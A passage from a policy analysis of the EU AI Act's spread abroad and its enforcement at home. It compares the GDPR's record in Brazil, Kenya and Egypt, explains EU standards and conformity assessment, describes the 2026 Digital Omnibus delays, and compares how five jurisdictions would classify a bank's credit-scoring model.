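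Musthafa and Arundhati (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders*, disagree with CEPA, arguing that the Act already influences other countries' laws, as well as policy documents of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. They compare legal texts, which can reveal a resemblance but can't by itself show where it came from. If a country counts as an imitator only when it enacts both the tier and a mandatory check before sale, CEPA is still roughly right that imitators are rare. They are fairly common if a statute only has to sort AI by risk.

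Almada and Radu worry instead that the Act could spread and do little good. They argue that because the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but can pass laws to keep the single market from fragmenting, the Commission wrote the AI Act mainly as a market law, modelled on product safety. That model suits lifts and toys, which engineers can test for defects. It gives weaker protection against harms such as discrimination, which depends partly on what a society considers fair. Countries that copy the text would copy this weakness, and some might believe they were importing Europe's standard of rights protection. Almada and Radu add that the EU pushed negotiations on a Council of Europe AI convention towards the Act's approach, although the convention could have compensated for this weakness.

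The argument also gives reason to doubt that the Act meets one of Bradford's conditions. If the Act is not especially strict on rights, a product that complies with it may still break another country's law, and firms would have less reason to treat the Act as a global standard.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that countries copying the Act also copy the constraint behind it. A national legislature can usually legislate on rights directly and add what the EU left out. Almada notes that Brazil's bill takes its framework from the Act but is meant to protect fundamental rights more strongly. South Korea changed the model in the other direction. So far, legislators have copied the Act less closely than Almada and Radu feared, but their changes have not always benefited the people it was meant to protect.

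### The record of the data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which controls how organisations use personal data, has applied in the EU since May 2018, so it has a longer record than the AI Act. Its influence has spread beyond the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, though the GDPR doesn't require this for Americans. They also count six countries, including Japan and New Zealand, that had adopted similar rules within about four years.

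A copied law may still have little effect. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, which had led to few lawsuits even in Europe, and Siegmann and Anderljung suspect that the copies also had limited effects. What happened after enactment is a better test of a copied law than its adoption, and Brazil's experience is well documented.

Brazil published its General Data Protection Law (LGPD) on 14 August 2018. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, lists it among the laws that the GDPR inspired. The first directors of Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, took office in November 2020, but the authority could not yet penalise anyone because it had no rules for calculating penalties. Oliveira (2024), in *Formação de jurisprudência administrativa pela ANPD*, dates those rules to 24 February 2023, four and a half years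 after the law was published. TozziniFreire's *Relatório das decisões da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* describes them as the step that allowed sanctions to begin.

The authority also started small. It had 50 civil servants in 2021, 121 in 2023 and 157 in 2025, according to slides ANPD presented to a committee of the Chamber of Deputies in December 2025. In all, 218 people worked there in September 2025, in a country of more than 210 million. The government has created 200 permanent posts and authorised up to 213 temporary hires. Some parts of the authority were still short of people, and its ombudsman's office reported fewer staff and rising demand in ANPD's *Relatório de Gestão* for 2025.

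By about mid-2025, according to TozziniFreire, the authority had opened 18 sanction proceedings and applied eight sanctions. Only one was a fine, of R$14,400 (about US$3,000), against a small company called Telekall. The legal maximum is R$50 million per infraction. Compliance Week, a trade publication, describes almost five years of "educational mode", in which the authority issued guidance and warnings but very few fines.

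Most of the sanctions went to public bodies, which the LGPD exempts from fines, so the single small fine is weaker evidence of the mimicry that Pritchett and colleagues describe than it looks. The sanctioned bodies included the Ministry of Health and the health department of Santa Catarina, which had not properly told more than 300,000 people about a security incident. A regulator that existed only for show would probably not have started by sanctioning a federal ministry.

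Counting fines also misses some changes in companies' conduct. In July 2024 the Brazilian authority ordered Meta to stop training AI models on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order about eight weeks later, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object.

Basic compliance is still patchy. In July 2026 the authority finished checking whether 56 public and private bodies had appointed a data protection officer and given people a way to contact that officer. TozziniFreire's *Progress on ANPD’s enforcement agenda over eight years of LGPD* (2026) reports that 27 complied, eight still had problems to fix and 21 didn't reply at all. The authority referred those 21 to its sanctions unit. The checks were partly prompted by an earlier government audit that had found bodies without such officers, so the figures are not a national compliance rate. But they show that some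 organisations felt able to ignore the regulator eight years after the law was published.

Kenya and Egypt passed their laws soon after Brazil. Most of the information below on their resources comes from ITIF, which collected it from other publications.

| | Brazil | Kenya | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | August 2018 | November 2019 | July 2020 |
| Working authority | Directors from November 2020; penalties possible from February 2023 | Commissioner from November 2020 | None by 2022 |
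| Staff and money | 157 civil servants in 2025; financial autonomy since 2026 | About a quarter of the resources that its 2022–2025 plan called for | Too little funding and expertise to set up the authority |
| Sanctions | Eight by mid-2025, including one fine of R$14,400 | Three fines in September 2023 alone, totalling about KSh 9.4 million (over US$60,000) | None possible without an authority |

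Kenya's data commissioner fined a digital lender, a bar and a school. The office had roughly a quarter of the resources it said it needed, yet it imposed far larger fines than Brazil's authority had. Two countries are limited evidence, but they suggest that a regulator's willingness to act and its legal powers matter as well as its budget. Egypt's problem arose at an earlier stage, because the authority its law provided for still did not exist two years after the law passed.

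Brazil's experience suggests that it can be premature to judge an AI law in its first years. In 2022 Brazil had a modern data protection statute, but its authority had a few dozen staff and had imposed no sanctions, so an observer could reasonably have called the law a façade. By 2026 Brazil had turned the authority into a full regulatory agency with its own enforcement department, and AI was among the agency's priorities for 2026–2027, according to CADE Project's *Brazil’s data protection authority sets enforcement priorities for 2026–2027*.

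The EU also had difficulty enforcing the GDPR itself. Almada and Radu suggest that the product safety model appealed to the AI Act's drafters partly because it might avoid these problems.

### Whether the copies cost poorer countries innovation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argues that these laws have done real damage. ITIF and its Center for Data Innovation generally oppose precautionary rules for technology, and ITIF's donors include large technology companies. Its position and funding are good reasons to check its evidence carefully, but not to dismiss it.

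ITIF calls the spread of EU digital law "regulatory imperialism". A government that wants personal data to flow freely from Europe needs an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. ITIF argues that this requirement pressures poorer countries into copying the GDPR, which restricts data flows, uses up scarce public money and moves firms' spending from new products to compliance. It expects copies of the AI Act to have the same effects.

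Bradford had already answered the charge of imperialism in 2014 by arguing that the EU's influence abroad was largely a by-product of building its own market. That argument is now less convincing for digital law. ITIF quotes Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, as saying of privacy in 2018, "We want to set the global standard." Wanting influence is still different from coercion, and Kenya and Brazil were free to weigh the drawbacks. But a country that depends on European customers has less room to refuse than the United States does.

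ITIF's report states that restrictions on data flows cut gross output by 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. These estimates, from a study ITIF published in 2021, cover a period too early for copies of the GDPR to have caused the losses. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, most of South Africa's data protection act took effect in 2020, and Indonesia passed its law in 2022. South Africa's economy also grew between 2013 and 2018, though slowly, so the 9.1% must be a comparison with the output a model predicts without restrictions, not an observed fall.

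The GDPR restricts transfers of data abroad but contains no general requirement to store it at home, although ITIF also treats the law as favouring data localisation (keeping data in the country). Some countries do require local storage, and the costs of building data centres that ITIF describes may be real there, but they come from that requirement rather than from the GDPR's limits on transfers.

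The evidence from Europe is much stronger. ITIF cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that EU firms cut data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% relative to American firms after the GDPR, and that the law raised the cost of data by 20% on average. Another study found that profits fell by an average of 8.1% and that smaller companies bore most of the burden. These results make it quite plausible that a similar law would be expensive for small firms in Nairobi or São Paulo. But they come from European firms under European enforcement, and the GDPR was partly meant to reduce the processing of personal data.

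This evidence is in some tension with ITIF's own complaint that regulators in Africa lack the resources to enforce their laws. Cape Verde's data protection authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and issued no fines. If firms can safely ignore a law, it should cost them less than the GDPR costs a German company. ITIF's best answer is that a law in a poor country can create paperwork without protecting people's data, since firms still have to wait for those approvals. That is a serious criticism, though Cape Verde is an awkward example of a GDPR copy because its data protection law dates from 2001, before the GDPR.

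Evidence from inside the borrowing countries is scarce. ITIF reports that Kenya attracted a lot of technology investment before its 2019 data law, but gives no comparable figure for afterwards. In Brazil, it cites research on firms selling privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use data while revealing less of it. By 2021 that market had 17 Western firms, up from none, and four Brazilian ones. Foreign firms gained more from the new demand, but the same research found that the law had encouraged Brazilian organisations to adopt these technologies, which is a kind of innovation.

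The clearest economic reply comes from a study that ITIF cites. Ferracane and colleagues (2023) found that adequacy decisions increased countries' digital trade by up to 14% and reduced trade costs by up to 9%. The EU tends to choose countries it already has close ties with, so the decisions may not explain all of the increase. ITIF uses the result to argue that the system excludes poorer countries. When it wrote, Argentina and Uruguay were the only countries in the Global South with an adequacy decision. Brazil received one in January 2026.

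Regulation may have benefits beyond trade. Crum argues that it can help companies by giving customers a reason to trust their products, although for AI this is still mostly a prediction. Privacy is another benefit, but it is harder to value in money than lost profit, so a study of company accounts will show the costs of a data law and leave out much of what people gain from it.

ITIF has good evidence that strict data rules impose costs on firms where regulators enforce them, but it hasn't shown that copying the GDPR reduced innovation in poorer countries. Its argument is strongest for a country that copies the whole law but lacks the staff to enforce it and gets no EU adequacy decision, because that country takes on the compliance costs without gaining trade or better privacy.

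### Why AI rules are harder to copy

A government that copies the AI Act can't expect a similar reward. The Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision, and Siegmann and Anderljung considered it implausible that the Act would spread through trade conditions. A Brazilian software company can sell to a German supermarket if its product meets EU requirements, whether or not Brazil has an AI law. Matching rules in Brazil might save the company some duplicated work.

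As Crum points out, AI also raises problems that regulators understand much less well than data protection, which could build on older privacy law. Almada thinks many countries may lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Brazil's check of 56 organisations involved fairly simple questions, such as whether each had appointed a data protection officer. An official inspecting the applicant-ranking software would have to decide whether it is high-risk, whether the training data represent the people who apply, and whether a store manager can realistically overrule it. An authority with a few dozen staff could do checks like Brazil's in its early years, but would struggle to inspect the software.

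Governments writing AI laws also have more alternatives than Brazil had when it wrote its data law, when the GDPR was the obvious model. They can look to China's rules for particular technologies, Japan's emphasis on innovation or Britain's reliance on existing regulators. The US government has openly opposed European digital regulation. The EU has also amended its own AI Act before the main duties have taken effect, so a country that copied the 2024 text may already have a law that differs from the current EU version.

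Many countries borrowing EU rules now have a data protection authority, an advantage they lacked in 2018. Brazil's authority already knows how to open an investigation, and under the pending bill it would coordinate the supervision of AI. It won't have to wait two years for its first directors, as it did before, but it will still need staff who can examine an AI model.

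## What the EU rules depend on at home

The AI Act relies on standards committees, testing bodies, product inspectors and courts to help decide what a high-risk system must do. Most of these institutions are older than the Act, so a foreign legislature that copies the text adopts its duties without the institutions behind them.

### One product, from design to market

If the developer of the applicant-ranking software wants to sell it in the EU once the high-risk duties apply, it must first find out what those duties mean for the software. The Act requires "sufficiently representative" training data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it gives no figures.

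The detail should come from harmonised standards. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the European Commission's request, and national standards organisations send experts to their joint AI committee, JTC 21. A developer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that an authority must assume the software meets the matching requirement until it can show otherwise. A developer may ignore the standard, but must then work out and defend its own reading of the law. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, and calls the standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

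The developer of hiring software then does the conformity assessment alone, comparing its quality management, technical file and design process with the Act's requirements. No outsider has to see the software before the supermarket buys it. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition can need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Developers of these systems may do their own assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission, so a shortage of standards creates more work for notified bodies. AI in a medical device or a lift goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often already involves a notified body.

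The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the letters seen on toys and phone chargers. The marking is the developer's own statement that the product complies, and no government has approved it. It allows the product to be sold throughout the single market, so a French authority can't insist on a second assessment before a Spanish company sells its software in France.

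The developer also has to register the software in an EU database, which the public can search except for entries on policing and migration. Some companies will conclude that their system, though on the high-risk list, poses no significant risk, which exempts it from the duties. They must still register it and keep a written assessment for the authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, shortened the registration form for these companies but kept the requirement to register.

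After the sale, a national market surveillance authority takes over. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can obtain documentation, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, request corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to it, and the Commission expects complaints to be essential to enforcement. Since the developer assessed its own software, one of the authority's inspectors may well be the first outsider to examine it.

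Equality bodies, data protection authorities and other bodies that protect fundamental rights have a separate role. If an equality body suspected that the rankings disadvantaged women, it could ask the market surveillance authority for the developer's documentation, and the authority would have to respond without undue delay.

Finally, the EU rules depend on courts. A developer can challenge a fine, and a rejected applicant can sue under discrimination law. National judges can refer questions about the Act to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation then applies in every member state. Judges in a non-EU country that copies the Act can read those rulings but can't refer questions of their own.

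### Why it resembles toy safety law

The EU built most of this system to move goods across borders. Until the mid-1980s, European governments tried to agree on detailed technical rules product by product, usually by unanimity, which was slow. The Court of Justice eased the problem slightly in 1979, when it held in *Cassis de Dijon* that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol. But governments could still block imports on genuine safety grounds, and their safety rules differed.

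Under the New Approach, agreed in 1985, legislators would set only the essential requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a child, and standards bodies would work out the technical details. Toys were among the first products covered, in 1988. A 2008 reform, the New Legislative Framework, set common rules for notified bodies, CE marking and market surveillance. The AI Act builds on that framework. *Notification*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator due to supervise AI, describes the authorisation of AI assessors as a procedure under the framework.

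The Act's basis in single-market law, which Almada and Radu criticised, also explains features that have little to do with AI. CE marking, notification and the single points of contact help 27 governments trust each other's checks. A country with one national market and one regulator doesn't have that problem, so it may not need some of the features it copies.

Even after decades of practice, the system can still fail. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone although a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the devices, though it had to act on evidence that something was wrong. The EU has since tightened the rules for medical devices. For most of the listed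 AI uses, no notified body will be involved, and inspectors will check only after the sale.

### How a broad phrase gets its working meaning

Engineers can agree fairly easily on how much force a toy must withstand, but deciding when data on job applicants are "sufficiently representative" is harder. The developer needs to know which groups to compare, how large a gap is acceptable, and whether the reference population is the country, the occupation or the people who apply.

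JTC 21 drafts a standard, national members and other interested parties comment on it during an enquiry, and the members normally hold a final vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the Act and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity depends on this citation. A company can therefore buy and follow a published standard that doesn't yet have this legal effect.

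Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists separate drafts on dataset quality and managing bias. Both were still in development in July 2026, as were drafts on human oversight, logging, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. For now, the developer has the phrase in the Act but no official method for applying it.

Private bodies write these standards, but the Court of Justice held in the *James Elliott* case of 2016 that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. Outsiders can't easily follow how the committees write them. The European Ombudsman took up a complaint that JTC 21 doesn't publish its agendas and minutes, and concluded that important questions about transparency remained. The texts also cost money. DIN (2026), the German standards organisation, sells the draft on AI risk management from €173.40, which is trivial for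 a government but less so for a small company or a charity that wants to know what the law requires. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profit groups access to harmonised standards on toy safety, because of the public interest in knowing the law.

Commission guidelines are the other main source for interpreting the rules. They don't bind the courts, but companies and regulators rely on them heavily. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The final version is due by August 2027. IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments, lists further guidelines that the Commission plans, including on who is responsible when several companies contribute to one system and when a modified system counts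 as new.

The Commission also supplies some of the paperwork. Public bodies and certain other deployers will have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. A city government that hired staff with the ranking software would have to do this, but the supermarket normally wouldn't. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027 and that deployers will have to use the final version. If a country copied the duty without a template, each city would have to decide what an assessment looks like, and some would no doubt write very short ones.

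A borrowing country can fill these gaps with ministry decrees, regulators' published decisions or references to international standards. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC had published 44 such standards by July 2026, but they aren't a complete substitute. ISO and IEC published one on AI management systems in 2023, and JTC 21 still wrote a European one for the AI Act.

The copied phrase can still be useful. Local officials may even give it a meaning that better suits local conditions, which Berkowitz and colleagues would consider an advantage.

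The Act's 2024 text required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council weakened this requirement in July 2026. Companies must now support the development of AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A country that still has the 2024 wording in its statute therefore has a stricter literacy rule than the EU, possibly unintentionally.

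### The position in late 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would have started.

| Part of the system | Original deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
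| Naming of fundamental-rights bodies | November 2024 | All 27 member states had done so by June |
| Harmonised standards | April 2025 | One published in October, the rest in development |
| Naming of national authorities | August 2025 | Nine states had named both required kinds by mid-June |
| Guidelines on classifying high-risk systems | February 2026 | Draft in May, final version due by August 2027 |
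| Duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The standards have the longest history of delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline and then a second, in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut in which members skip the final vote if the enquiry on a draft goes well, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first version may contain problems that somebody has already pointed out.

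The only finished standard covers quality management, meaning how a developer organises its compliance. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It is less clear whether the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The standard is a useful start, but a well-organised company can still build a biased ranking model. The draft standard on risk management, which deals more directly with such problems, finished its public enquiry in Germany only on 11 November.

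Each member state needs a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine states had named both: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12, including Germany and France, had draft laws or announcements, or had named only one. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Several bills were in progress at the time, so the count has probably risen since.

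Other counts are quite different. An April 2026 version of the European Commission's list gave single points of contact for only eight countries, three of them awaiting final adoption. Denmark and Finland were missing, although both had laws in force. By contrast, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, from the law firm CMS, argues that the states did comply with their duty to notify authorities. The 2,000 probably include existing product inspectorates, such as those for medical devices and machinery. If so, the count shows that the EU has plenty of inspectors for products containing AI, but not that anyone is ready to inspect hiring software.

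Member states also organize supervision differently. Cyprus gave all of it to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. For fundamental rights, Hungary and Latvia each named one body and Spain named 20. Whether a borrowing country has "the EU model" of supervision therefore depends on which member state it is compared with.

Information on staffing is much scarcer. The Act requires adequate money, people and expertise, and governments must report on these to the Commission every two years, but there is no good EU-wide figure for the number of people working on high-risk systems. The best-known number, reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), instead covers the Commission unit that evaluates the most advanced general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism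 within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Lawmakers apparently saw the problem, since the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, depend on national budgets for their money.

There is no dependable count of notified bodies under the AI Act either. The European Commission cited delays in designating them as one reason for proposing the Omnibus. A member state can't designate any without a notifying authority, and at least six states had no such authority in June. A developer can use a notified body in another member state, so having none at home matters less than it would in a country that had to train all its own assessors.

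The Omnibus also temporarily allows bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, without a separate designation under the AI Act. This allowance lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, ending in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. It will help manufacturers who want an early assessment, but the assessors will need the AI Act designation by the time most of the work arrives.

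### No working original to compare with

The EU's high-risk rules have no enforcement record because nobody has yet had to comply with them. For now, observers can't judge whether regulators in South Korea or Vietnam enforce their rules better or worse than the EU does.

The parts of the Act that already apply provide little evidence about whether 27 sets of national inspectors can supervise AI in hiring, credit and education. The first bans took effect in February 2025, but when the Commission reviewed them in May 2026, it concluded that it was too early to assess how they were working, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk, but that enforcement concerns general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises centrally.

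Evidence will arrive gradually after the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. A developer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model of high-risk system before then can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. So a version of the ranking software that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Most software changes often, which limits the exemption, but regulators will have to decide which updates are significant, and the first couple of years of statistics may reflect those decisions more than the safety of AI.

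Researchers can still compare legal texts and institutions, and they can use older EU rules as rough precedents, with product safety law for the method and the GDPR for the subject matter. But a study that finds a borrowed AI law "less effective than the EU's" before 2028 is comparing how the borrowed law works in practice with how the EU intends its own law to work.

### Two readings of the delay

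A kinder reading is that the EU put the steps in a sensible order after a bad start. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so engineers were working out the details of a law that was still changing. It makes little sense to fine companies under requirements that nobody has explained. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because standards and national authorities were late, and warned that keeping the original date would raise costs. They also left the core duties for listed uses in place. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and other support, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which makes it harder to postpone the duties quietly.

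The harsher reading is that the design is too burdensome. The EU had 40 years of experience with product standards, a large body of experts and two years between the Act's entry into force and the planned start, and it still wasn't ready. A single committee had to write standards on data, bias and human oversight that would work for hiring, policing and education. Besides moving dates, the Omnibus exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements and directed the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law. It also allowed the Commission to limit some duties where other product laws already give the same protection. Those changes suggest lawmakers thought parts of the original design duplicated existing rules.

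Neither reading easily explains why most governments missed the deadline for naming their national authorities. Naming an agency doesn't require a technical standard, so the order of the steps can't be the cause. It isn't a very heavy task either, and Cyprus and Malta, two of the smallest states, managed it while Germany and France were still working on their laws. Ordinary politics, including arguments between ministries over who gets the job, probably explains much of the delay. A country that copies the rules and has only one government might avoid some of those arguments, or it might have worse ones.

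On balance, sequencing better explains why the date changed, and the demanding design explains why the standards took so long. If the main standards are ready and cited in time, and the duties start on 2 December 2027, the delay will look like a scheduling error that the EU corrected. If lawmakers postpone the duties again even though the standards are ready, it will be very hard to blame the schedule.

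## Comparing what counts as high-risk

Suppose a bank builds its own AI model to score loan applicants on their income, debts and payment history. A loan officer reads the score and the rest of the file, then decides. This is an ordinary use of AI, but AI law is awkward to apply to it. The bank never sells the model, so rules written for sellers may not cover it. And because a person decides, the bank can argue that the model only gives advice.

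The five laws and bills treat this bank differently, and in Canada the answer also depends on which version of the bill applies.

### The loan under the EU Act

The EU's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes AI intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score". The only exception in that entry is for detecting financial fraud. A bank that builds such a model for itself is still covered, because the Act also applies to a company that puts a system into service "for own use". *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, interprets the European Commission's draft guidelines the same way. The bank is therefore both provider and deployer, and has both sets of duties.

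The bank's better hope is an exemption. Under the provision set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to show that the system does at least one of these things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders.
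- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing a text.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by searching or indexing files.

Under the same article, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, including their economic situation. Scoring a loan applicant does that, so the exemption is unavailable even though the score somewhat resembles preparation for the officer's decision, and no matter how carefully the officer reads the file.

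The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reach the same result through different reasoning. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the list, and a provider can't avoid high-risk classification simply by requiring a person to take part. Software that scores or ranks people does more than a narrow procedural task, and software that evaluates a particular case does more than prepare for a decision. Splitting the model into modules that each look harmless wouldn't help either, because the Commission would classify the combination. The final version may differ, but the profiling rule is in the Act itself, so softer guidelines wouldn't exempt the bank's system.

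The draft is more lenient about what the loan is for. It excludes credit that the Commission considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards, travel loans and borrowing to trade securities. The entry on credit scoring contains no such limit. The Commission bases it on the heading above the entry, which refers to "essential private services". The same model could therefore be high-risk for a mortgage and unregulated for a holiday loan, but it is high-risk if a bank intends it for both. The draft also excludes loans to companies, even if the bank checks the owner's personal credit. Someone who borrows through a small company could therefore get less protection than someone who borrows the same amount in their own name.

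### The same loan in four other countries

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* describes two tests that a system must meet to be high-impact under South Korea's AI Basic Act. The system may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and its use falls in a listed area. One listed area is judgments with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan screening". Loan screening is clearly on the list, but it is less clear that a bank using AI for it has any duties.

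The Brazilian wording used here comes from *Complementação de Voto*, which Gomes, the bill's rapporteur in the Senate, put to a committee shortly before the Senate passed the bill in December 2024. Its high-risk category covers AI that assesses eligibility for private and public services "considered essential" (*considerados essenciais*), but doesn't name credit. The original 2023 bill did name credit scoring, so a bank could argue that senators removed it on purpose. A credit applicant's lawyer could reply that credit is essential in the ordinary sense of the word, much as the European Commission assumes. The central bank would probably settle the point, because under the bill, sector regulators must draw up detailed lists of what is and isn't high-risk.

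As tabled in 2022, Canada's bill defined a high-impact system as one that met "the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". It listed no such systems, and the government never issued the regulations, so nobody could have told the bank whether the bill covered its model. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed a list of seven classes. One covered decisions on whether to provide services to an individual, and on their type, cost and priority. A loan is a service, so the amended bill would very likely have covered the model.

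Vietnam's law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the criteria as the system's effect on human rights, safety and security; its field of use; its range of users; and the scale of its impact. A bank's scoring model could plausibly be high-risk on all of these. But the law leaves the list of high-risk systems to the prime minister, so the statute alone doesn't determine whether the model is high-risk.

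| | EU | South Korea | Brazil (committee text) | Canada | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | Yes | The use is, but the bank may deny that it "provides" AI | Probably, if credit counts as essential | As tabled: unknown. As amended: very likely | Depends on the prime minister's list |
| Who classifies it first? | The bank | The bank, which can ask the science ministry to confirm | The bank, if it chooses to | The bank | The bank |
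| Is the list closed or open? | Closed | Open | Open | As tabled: no list. As amended: open | Open |
| Who can change it? | The Commission, within eight areas | The government, by presidential decree | Regulators, after public consultation | The cabinet, by regulation | The prime minister |
| Who can challenge the classification? | The supervisory authority, to which anyone can complain | The ministry, including after a complaint | The authority can reclassify; the bank can petition | The minister could demand records; applicants had no procedure | Authorities, through audits |
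| What follows if the model is covered? | All high-risk duties from December 2027, and an explanation for applicants who ask | Notice, risk and explanation plans, human supervision, records | Testing, bias measures, impact assessment, and rights to an explanation and human review | Risk reduction, monitoring, a public description | Audits, and certification before use for some systems |

Banks in Vietnam that were using such a model before March 2026 have until September 2027 to comply, six months longer than firms in most other sectors.

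### The Korean gap

At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described how a bank like this one might argue that it has no duties. 김 (2026) reported this in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, a ZDNet Korea article on the confusion over where high-impact AI begins.

The argument depends on the verb "provide". The Korean Act puts its duties on two kinds of AI business operator. A developer makes AI and provides it. The other kind uses AI provided by a developer to provide AI products or services. The bank makes AI but provides loans, and the model never leaves its offices, so the bank can argue that it isn't a developer. It can also argue that it isn't the other kind of operator, because no developer provided it with AI. Kang warned that a bank using its own AI for something as consequential as loan screening could conclude that it was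 neither, and called that reading out of step with reality.

The duty to tell people about the AI could disappear along with the other duties. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that software scored the application has little reason to question the score or ask for a remedy. Kang objected that a test based on internal or external use leaves out the people the system affects.

Kang proposed clarifying who counts as an operator so that nobody can read the law as exempting in-house systems. Kang did not say that the law exempts them.

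There are two good arguments against the bank. First, the legislature named loan screening in the definition of high-impact AI, and lenders rarely give borrowers their scoring models. If in-house models fell outside the Act, much of that entry would have no effect. Second, the duties extend to operators that provide services using high-impact AI, and a loan that depends on an AI score is arguably such a service. But this argument assumes the bank is an operator, which is the point in dispute. The first argument is stronger but not decisive, because the entry would still apply to software companies that sell scoring models to banks.

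The bank's reading would also give banks a strange incentive to build their own models. A software company that sold the bank a model would clearly be providing AI and would have to comply, but the bank could avoid the duties altogether by building the same model itself. Large banks are the most likely to have the staff to do this, and they also have the most customers.

Loan applicants in South Korea would still have some protection under other laws. The credit information law lets people ask for an explanation of an automated credit evaluation. The data protection law gives them rights against fully automated decisions, but those rights would help little here because the loan officer makes the decision.

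The other four texts avoid most of this problem. The EU text includes the words "for own use". Vietnam's definition of a provider includes anyone who puts a system into use under their own name, even if someone else developed it, and its definition of a deployer covers professional use. Canada's bill would have applied to anyone who developed a system or managed its operation in the course of interprovincial or international trade. Brazil's definition of a developer fits the bank almost exactly, because it includes someone who builds AI to use in a service they provide.

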